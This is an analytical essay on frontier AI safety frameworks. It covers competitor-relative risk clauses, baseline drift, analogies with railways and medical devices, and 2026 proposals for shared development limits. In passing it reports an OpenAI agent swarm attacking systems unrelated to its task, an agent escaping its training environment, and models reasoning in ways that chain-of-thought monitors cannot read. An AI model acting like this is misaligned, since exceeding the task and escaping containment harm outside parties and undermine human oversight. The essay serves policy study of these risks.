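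Compliance improved slowly. By METR's count, twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had not. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks that month. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among them would have scored 54%. These scores measure the quality of the frameworks, so a company could score badly and still have kept its word. But the same assessment found the companies' promises so vague that it was difficult to tell whether they had kept them. That falls short of the Seoul commitments, in which the signatories accepted that outsiders should be able to assess a breach.

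The ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, listed the following summit for 19 and 20 February 2026 in India in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Neither that summit nor any later agreement appears to have replaced the Seoul commitments or settled what a threshold may measure. Anthropic gave up its unilateral promise four days after the summit was due to end.

There is no formal remedy if a company breaks the Seoul promise. The signatories did not agree on a penalty, a complaints procedure, anyone to judge disputes or a way for a company to withdraw. Bengio said when they signed that regulation would have to accompany the commitments. Governments can criticise a company or ask it for the information it promised to share with them, and customers and staff can leave. California can penalise a developer that doesn't follow its own published framework. But if the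 framework includes an exception for rivals, a company could use that exception and still be following the framework, even though it would be breaking the Seoul promise on the strict reading.

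## Whether comparison with rivals leaves any fixed standard of proof

The Seoul signatories agreed that outsiders should be able to tell when a company has breached its own threshold. This requires the threshold to stay fixed long enough for someone to check it. Critics of competitor clauses object that a standard based on rivals cannot stay fixed that long.

If a developer has to show only that its model is no worse than a rival's, or that it adds little to the risk from rivals' models, then it has less to prove when those models are more dangerous. No level of risk is high enough to stop a release under this standard, because any new model looks harmless once enough dangerous ones exist. Developers could each pass the test at every release and still together reach a level of risk that none of them would have accepted in one step.

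Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, think it is generally sensible to measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds, but they object to using competitors' models as the baseline. They found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with a safety framework did this, explicitly or implicitly. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft compares its models with the open-weight models currently available, and Amazon with "existing tools", which might include other models.

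The critics make four separate claims, and defenders of the clauses have a different reply to each.

### The least careful developer sets the level

Suppose five developers each keep the yearly risk of a catastrophe from their own model to 1 in 1,000, for a total of 5 in 1,000. The fifth then releases a model with a risk of 10 in 1,000. The other four relax their safeguards until each has a risk of 9 in 1,000, and the total rises to 10 + (4 × 9) = 46 in 1,000. Each of the four can still truthfully claim to be more protective than the fifth. If they had kept their old safeguards, the total would have been 14 in 1,000. The fifth developer accounts for 9 of the extra 41, and the response of the other four accounts for 32.

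Williams and colleagues warn that a single defector could set off a sudden drop in safety standards across the industry. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

OpenAI's defenders can reply that its clause would not allow this, because OpenAI has to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Going from 1 to 9 in 1,000 would fail that test if the risks were separate. But if the risk comes from attackers who would all have switched to the careless developer's model, the total of 46 in 1,000 counts the same attacks more than once. In the extreme case, the true total is 10 in 1,000 whether or not the other four developers relax. The calculation therefore works well for loss of control but badly for misuse if attackers can switch freely.

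But attackers may not switch between models so freely. Williams and colleagues point out that they would have to know which model is the most dangerous. A terrorist might simply use the most famous one, and would get more help if its developer lowered its safeguards to match an obscure rival's. The relative-risk argument also requires that attackers gain nothing from using two models together, which Williams and colleagues think is unlikely because models have different strengths. And some harms don't involve attackers. If a model sometimes gives dangerous health advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, whatever other models are available.

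The reply is therefore a good one for OpenAI on paper, provided the company strictly applies its condition on overall risk. It does not defend Google DeepMind's security rule, under which matching other developers is enough.

Competition can also raise standards, as Anthropic's idea of a "Race to the Top" assumes. The forum post *Don't rely on a race to the top* objects that this works slowly, since Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic published the first one. Standards could fall much faster, because a company can loosen a filter in an afternoon.

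### The baseline drifts

Suppose a developer may release any model that adds no more than 10% to the existing risk. After the first release, the existing risk includes that model, so the next developer may add 10% of a larger number. Ten such releases multiply the risk by 1.1^10, or about 2.6, and twenty-five multiply it by almost 11.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, attributes this danger to "post-AI" baselines, which include the most dangerous models already available. A "pre-AI" baseline excludes modern AI. The paper found that developers did not consistently specify which kind they used, so a reader who sees "low marginal risk" may not know what the risk is being compared with.

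Developers can also stay within a limit on each release by taking smaller steps. If the limit is 10%, a release that would add 30% to total risk is forbidden, but three releases that each add a little over 9% are allowed and have the same result. *Marginal risk is BS*, a forum post, makes this point and adds that the number of developers matters too. If ten companies each add 1% in a month, total risk rises by about 10%, and at that pace it would more than triple in a year. The post suggests that limiting how fast a developer may add risk would make more sense than limiting each step, though its author had not seen anyone propose this.

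These calculations assume that every developer uses its full allowance and that nothing reduces the risk in the meantime. In practice, software companies fix security flaws, governments prepare for pandemics and developers retire old models. A second model with the same abilities as the first may also add much less to misuse than the first did. So the risk need not compound as fast as calculated, and in some periods it might fall.

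A rule about marginal risk does not guarantee that defences will improve fast enough to keep total risk from rising. If each release raised the risk by the full 10% allowance and better defences then cut it by 5%, ten releases would raise it by about 55%. To keep it level, defenders would have to cut it by about 9% after each release, and no developer using such a rule has to check whether they do.

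### Two developers can each cite the other

Two developers can each say correctly that their own model adds no risk, because attackers could use the other's. They are then like the two gunmen in Parfit's example, who shoot the same person at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed. A rule that lets each company sell its model whenever the other is selling one gives neither a reason to stop.

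One company's release may also cause another's. Suppose the risk is 4 in 1,000 whether one of the two models is available or both are. The second company is certain to release its model if the first does, but only 40% likely to do so otherwise. The expected risk is then 4 in 1,000 if the first company releases and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 in 1,000 if it holds back, so its release adds 2.4 in 1,000. An analyst who assessed the first model only after both were out would find that it added no risk, because the second model alone would carry the same 4 in 1,000.

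*Marginal risk is BS* argues that since there are only three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should naively be only three to ten times lower than the total. If the total is unacceptable, dividing it by ten is unlikely to make it acceptable. But marginal risk may look even smaller than this estimate suggests. Suppose three developers each have an independent 90% chance of building an extremely powerful AI, the first one built decides what happens to everyone, and it has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe whoever builds it. The total risk is 49.95%, and without one of the developers it would be 49.5%. Each developer could therefore report that it adds less than half a percentage point to a risk of about 50%.

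A defender of relative-risk arguments can reply that the comparison is often not circular, because the rival model was released first. If attackers already have an open model, no later decision by another developer can take it away from them, so the charge of circularity is weak. The charge is much stronger when two companies are still developing closed models and each is hurrying because of the other.

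Courts have dealt with a similar excuse. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who works at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would be enough to cause the disease. Each mine's operator can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some jurisdictions would still hold every operator liable, because their courts drop the usual requirement that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. Williams and colleagues think AI companies could face the same kind of claim, although they did not attempt a full legal analysis. A company that installed a safeguard and later weakened it would also find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

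### The company judges evidence it can barely see

To use a competitor clause properly, a company must judge whether the rival's model is dangerous enough, whether the rival's safeguards are weaker, and whether lowering its own safeguards would leave the overall risk about the same. If it got each judgment right 80% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all three right about 51% of the time.

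Companies find it hard to judge whether even their own models need stricter safeguards. Williams and colleagues point to Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025 with its stricter Level 3 safeguards before determining whether the model needed them. That uncertainty was acceptable because Anthropic responded by adding protection. A company that relied on a rival's dangerous abilities to justify less protection would be doing so under the same kind of uncertainty.

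A company judging a rival's safeguards might mistake a different method for a weaker one. Two developers can reach the same level of protection through different combinations of training and filters, and an outsider sees only some of these measures. The company also has an incentive to conclude that its rival is careless, because it can then lower its own safeguards, which saves money and attracts customers. Williams and colleagues expect companies to overrate their own safeguards and underrate their competitors', so the mistakes would tend to favour lowering safeguards.

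The best reply is that absolute risk is even harder to measure. Williams and colleagues accept that relative risk is usually easier to estimate, since catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence of how often to expect them. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for cases where an organisation wants to replace an existing process with an AI system and nobody knows how often either one is right. The true answers may arrive too late, cost too much to obtain or never become known. Comparing the two systems is then more practical than measuring each against the truth.

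The argument for comparison is good where one organisation can examine both systems, but a frontier developer can rarely examine a careless rival's closed model. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but both had agreed to it.

### Three ways to hold the standard still

If the 10% limit refers to the risk in 2021 rather than on the day of release, the first release that adds 10% passes. A second 10% increase would bring the risk to about 21% above the 2021 level, so that release fails and the drift stops.

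OpenAI and Anthropic use baselines with fixed dates for some dangers. OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline in its "net new" test and in its threshold for biological and chemical weapons, and a 2024 baseline for AI that speeds up AI research. It gives no date for hacking, where a model reaches the High threshold if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks. A company that read "existing" as "existing today" could argue that a bottleneck no longer counted once a rival's model had removed it.

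Anthropic now mentions the best models of 2023 only for its novel weapons threshold. But in June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* reported that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline whenever it assessed a model before safeguards.

Fixing the comparison date sets the standard for whether a model is dangerous, but not for how strong its safeguards must be. Under OpenAI's clause, a model could count as High by the 2021 standard and still get weaker safeguards because of a rival's release in 2026.

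The Frontier Model Forum adds that a fixed baseline does not account for changes in the world unrelated to AI. It also thinks a company might be unable to keep to one if others went ahead with weaker safeguards. There is some sign that companies revisit old standards when they start to matter. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI began rewriting its rules, which mostly date from 2023, as its models approached the critical thresholds in them. A company that moved its baseline forward with each rewrite would bring back the drift in larger, less frequent steps.

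**A cap on total risk** directly addresses what people care about, the combined risk from all developers, but a company cannot apply it alone. In the example of the five developers, suppose the cap is 5 in 1,000. The careless developer alone uses twice that allowance, so the other four would have to stop entirely, and the total would still be 10 in 1,000. Under a voluntary cap, developers that complied would therefore lose out to the one that ignored it. Someone with authority over all five would have to estimate the total risk and divide up the allowance, and Williams and colleagues note that there may be no regulator or other body monitoring the total.

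Under an **absolute ceiling**, a company may take rivals into account, but only up to a fixed limit that no comparison can raise. The table shows how each rule applies to the four careful developers after the fifth has released its model. All risks are per 1,000, and the sums assume they are separate.

| Rule for the four careful developers | Risk from each of them | Sum for all five |
|---|---|---|
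| Keep the original limit | 1 | 14 |
| Stay more protective than the careless developer | 9 | 46 |
| The same, with a ceiling of 5 | 5 | 30 |
| The same, with a ceiling of 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Keep the sum to 5, if possible | 0 | 10 |

A ceiling can't undo what the careless developer has done, but it limits how far other developers follow. It is also the only one of the three repairs that works when the company has misjudged its rival, because it doesn't depend on the comparison.

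The drawback of a fixed risk ceiling is clearest when a company's comparison with its rivals is correct. If attackers already have an equally good open model, a company that obeys its ceiling may lose business without preventing any attacks. Whether the ceiling is still worth keeping depends on how often companies would correctly identify such cases, and they would probably often get them wrong because rivals are hard to observe.

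A ceiling stated as a probability is also hard to apply. It requires the developer to estimate its model's absolute risk, and developers have turned to relative arguments partly because they struggle to do that. A company could instead state the limit as a minimum level of protection. Anthropic, for example, plans to keep its filters at least as robust against known biological and chemical weapons as its first ones were, whatever its rivals do. Constantin reports a newer example from OpenAI, which in August 2026 made a monitoring system mandatory for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity.

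An outsider with access to the records could check whether OpenAI was running the monitor and how quickly it raised alerts, without knowing anything about another company. The monitoring requirement is therefore a fixed standard of conduct. This is weaker than a fixed standard of proof, because a developer can run every required safeguard and still have a dangerous model.

### Railways and medical devices

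Other industries judge safety by comparison, with varied results. French railways use a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". As Williams and colleagues describe it, a new system must be no more dangerous than "the existing state of the art". "Globally" means that designers consider the total risk, so a driverless metro could have slightly more accidents at the doors if a drop in collisions made up for them.

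If the best comparable railway line has 4 serious accidents per billion journeys, a new line must have no more than 4. If the new line has 3, the next one must match that. A careless operator whose line has 10 doesn't change the requirement, because that line is not the state of the art. The standard can therefore only stay the same or get stricter, as long as designers predict the risk accurately, which years of accident records help them do. The principle also assumes that people already accept the risk of existing railways. Frontier AI has no comparable record of a level of risk that the public has lived with and accepted.

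The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often lets a company sell a medical device without a clinical trial if the company shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market. The new device must have the same intended use. Its technology may differ if it raises no different questions of safety and the company shows that the device is as safe and effective as the older one. Once the FDA clears a device, other companies can compare their own products with it. The oldest devices in these chains of comparison were on sale before Congress created the system in 1976, and regulators had never systematically tested whether they were safe.

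The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to review its process for clearing medical devices. In *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), the institute's committee concluded that the process could not become a real test of safety and effectiveness as long as the standard was equivalence to an earlier device. It recommended a new system, but the FDA kept the existing one. The committee objected that clearance did not show whether devices were safe, but it did not claim that those on sale were unsafe.

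In *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (2011), Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen counted 113 device recalls between 2005 and 2009 that the FDA judged to carry a risk of serious injury or death. The FDA had cleared 80 of the devices (71%) by comparison with older ones. It had approved 21 (19%) through its stricter process, which usually requires clinical evidence, and 8 (7%) had been exempt from review.

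These figures do not show that comparison produces more dangerous devices, because the FDA clears far more devices that way than it approves through the stricter process. In 2009, the US Government Accountability Office reported that about 31% of the devices makers had listed with the FDA had been cleared by comparison, and about 1% had been approved through the stricter process. On those rough proportions, the strictly reviewed devices had several times as many serious recalls per device, presumably because they include the riskiest products, such as implants that keep patients alive. The study better supports the narrower conclusion that many devices capable of killing people had reached the market without clinical trials.

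A metal hip implant shows how a chain of comparisons can go wrong. The FDA cleared the ASR XL hip, made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy, without a clinical trial, based on its resemblance to earlier devices. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced the chain of comparisons through 95 devices, going back more than five decades. DePuy recalled the hip in 2010, after British data showed that about 13% of patients had needed another operation within five years.

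This case shows how small differences can accumulate, though a single case cannot show how often this happens. If each device in a line of twenty failed 3% more often than the one before, a difference too small for a reviewer to notice, the last would fail about 1.8 times as often as the original. A maker may also combine features from several older devices, even if nobody has tested those features together.

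The railway baseline tends to rise while the medical one can fall, for two reasons. The railway designer has to match the state of the art, whereas the device maker can choose any suitable device that is legally available for comparison, even a mediocre one or, in some circumstances, one that another maker has since recalled. The railway comparison also concerns risk itself and can be checked against accident records, whereas a reviewer of medical devices often has to infer risk from similarity of design.

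The AI companies' clauses are closer to the medical model in both respects. A developer compares its model with a careless rival's and infers the risk mostly from capability tests and published descriptions of safeguards. OpenAI improves on the medical rule by promising to stay more protective than the rival, but the rival is still one that lacks comparable safeguards.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to standards "as stringent as the current ecosystem baseline" and share enough information for others to check. Such a commitment would work like the French principle if the baseline were the best current practice, and like the medical rule if it were the least protective model on sale. The forum does not specify which it means. Anthropic's general upleveling commitment is closer to the French principle. However, Anthropic can release a model before matching the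 better safeguard, whereas a French railway cannot open a new line until it has met the standard.

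## September to December 2026: proposals for limits that bind all developers

A developer that justifies its own risk by pointing to the risk from its rivals assumes that those rivals will continue regardless of what it does. If every developer had to stop at the same point, that assumption would be false, and each would again have to show that its own model was safe enough to go further. In autumn 2026, senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic proposed such stopping points, though both companies' policies still made allowances for competition.

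### Calls to slow down together

In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind*. About a week later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He was also worried by the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

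Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably.

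On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). These measures are ways to check on a company, but none sets a point at which it must stop. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

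Altman also said publicly that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pachocki has said the same. This position is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's competitor clause.

### Perplexity as a common measure

On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) made a more specific proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, that developers adopt "common limits" based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example was a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

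Perplexity is relevant to that milestone because OpenAI researchers including Pachocki found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing anything down. A monitor that reads written reasoning would then have less information to use.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. The higher the probabilities it gives to the tokens that actually come next, the lower its perplexity. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between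 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. The drop from 0.76 to 0.68 is the same size as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and he thinks another burst of progress in this kind of training could come as soon as 2027. Developers may have little time to agree on the first limit if it is to come before those capabilities.

On 30 November, OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and proof of sufficient safeguards before a developer passes each threshold. They argued that careful companies would otherwise fall behind, citing OpenAI's own experience. In September one of its agents had broken out of the closed environment used for training, and the company had temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models. They said this pause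 had put OpenAI at a real disadvantage against competitors.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the statement does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The limits could also loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. If "human abilities" includes what people can do with AI tools, each new model could raise the limit for the next, and the baseline would drift again. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary, calls the statement a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair unless developers agree on a demanding first milestone.

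### Whether perplexity can be compared

Companies split text into tokens differently, so their perplexity scores per token are not comparable. Suppose companies A and B each have a model that gives the word "unbelievable" a probability of 1/8 in a sentence. A's model treats the word as one token, so its perplexity on the word is 8. B's model splits the word into three tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2. The probability of the whole word is still 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, but the perplexity per token is only 2. If the rule stopped any model with a perplexity below 4, it would stop B's model but not A's, although both predicted the word equally well.

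*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) raised this objection on the day Pachocki's essay appeared. It argued that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any limit that ignored the difference. OpenAI employees replied that the company was not making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. They are right that the arithmetic is easy. If both companies divide by the number of words instead of tokens, A and B get the same score. But the companies would also have to test their models on the same text, and someone would have to keep that text out of the training data, because a model is better at predicting text it has seen before.

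A more serious weakness of perplexity is that it measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach the model to solve problems and act as an agent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit on perplexity would have missed most of the company's progress in that time.

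Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied to Pachocki on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own curve and welcomed the search for shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using perplexity as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary in Japanese, lists them:

- It does not register gains from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same score in pretraining, but reached 130, 133 and 140 on an index of overall capability.
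- A company can shift its score by changing how it trains the model or formats the test.
- A limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

A pretraining limit of 0.89 would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. GPT-4.5 scored about 0.876 in pretraining and 137 on the capability index, while o3 scored about 0.902 and 149.

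Anthropic would therefore combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitors and how much AI speeds up AI research. A combination would be harder to game than a single number, but harder to agree on, because companies would have to decide what to do when the measures conflicted. Limits on computing power have a different problem. Tenobrus of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, not from using more of it.

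### Amodei's call for a law

Amodei published a second essay on the same day as OpenAI's statement. In it, he outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier.

The speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic will wait 14 days voluntarily. The difference indicates how much longer Anthropic is prepared to wait if its rivals must wait too. Suppose a company needs 90 days to build each model and can't start until it may use the previous one. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle from 90 days to 104, and a 90-day wait would lengthen it to 180, but each model would still help build the next.

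| Proposal | What triggers the limit | What a developer must show to pass | Who checks | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki, 22 November | A level of perplexity, combined with other measurements | That people can understand and monitor AI to an agreed standard | Developers test one another's safety cases | The first level and the exact milestone |
| OpenAI, 30 November | Successive levels of capability relative to people | Sufficient safeguards, and at the first level that people can still monitor models | Not stated | The first level, the inspector and the penalty |
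| Amodei, 30 November | For the speed limit, a new frontier model | That the waiting period is over; separate rules would require risk assessments, tests and audits | Auditors and embedded evaluators | Legislators would have to turn an "early outline" into a bill |
| Kaplan, 4 December | Several measures of capability and research speed | Still to be agreed | Developers share data with one another | Where the limits would be |

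Pachocki's proposal comes closest to restoring an absolute standard. Developers would write safety cases for models near the limit, and none could pass by citing a rival's weak safeguards. The proposal would also bring back the difficulty that led companies to relative arguments. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a reply to Davidmanheim, argued that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that developers are unlikely to find out soon. A limit that nobody could pass would become an indefinite halt, and companies would be tempted to redefine the milestone.

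### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and a promise not to build better models could look like such an agreement. In his September essay, Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

The difficulty depends on what the companies agree to do. They can share test methods or accident reports without limiting any product, but a joint promise to stop training at a certain level directly limits products.

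One way around the problem is to exempt such agreements from antitrust law. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Companies might indeed use an exemption for safety coordination to protect their profits, which is a reason to keep it narrow and let regulators attend the talks.

A law like the one Amodei outlined would largely avoid the problem, since companies that obey the same statute have not made an agreement with each other. Each company is also free to pause alone. The legal risk is greatest when a company promises to stop if its rivals stop too, which is the promise it needs if it fears falling behind.

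### What a pact would need

A pact that left out some developers would weaken the relative-risk argument but not eliminate it. Suppose six developers each have an independent 2% chance of losing control of a model if they train past the limit. The chance of at least one failure is 11.4% if all six go ahead, and 2% if five join the pact and only the sixth goes ahead. But if the sixth is careless enough to have a 10% chance of failure, and would have trailed the others without the pact, most of the benefit could disappear. The strategic argument therefore still applies unless the pact covers the developers most likely to take the lead.

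Misuse is harder to contain, because one unguarded model can serve every attacker. The most important case is Chinese companies that release open-weight models. If the best of them is six months behind and the pact's members need a year to reach the milestone, that company could release a model beyond the limit halfway through their wait. Members could then argue that holding back any longer would prevent few attacks. The gap might last longer if outsiders learn mainly by copying the members' models, because they could not copy models that nobody had trained. But Stein-Perlman warns that members would keep improving their algorithms during a pause on training, and that China could steal the results and end the pause. He would prefer caps on computing power.

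Amodei would seek an agreement with China while keeping American export controls on the country. He reports that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline could help the governments respond to an accident, but it wouldn't commit either country to a limit.

Evaluators would have to verify compliance inside the companies, because a limit on training applies to models that outsiders never see. Open-weight models are a partial exception, since anyone can test one after its release. METR's autumn review of Anthropic is somewhat encouraging, because METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk despite heavy redactions. Members of a pact would mainly need a similar conclusion about whether each company was above or below the limit. They would have to trust an evaluator whose evidence they couldn't read, so it would help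 if several evaluators each had access to every member. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already promises access to evaluators from more than one organisation.

Evaluators can report a breach but can't punish it. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. Suppose a company gains $1 billion by breaking a limit, keeps the money even if inspectors catch it, and is caught half the time. The penalty would have to exceed $2 billion to make the breach unprofitable on average, but the maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million.

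The pact would also need a rule for what the other members may do after someone defects. If one breach released everyone, the agreement would work like a competitor clause with more signatories, and the least careful member could end it. But careful companies might refuse to sign a pact that still bound them after others broke it. A compromise would let members exceed the limit after evaluators had confirmed the breach, but only as far as the defector had, and with a minimum level of safeguards that no breach could lower. They would return to the limit once the defector did.
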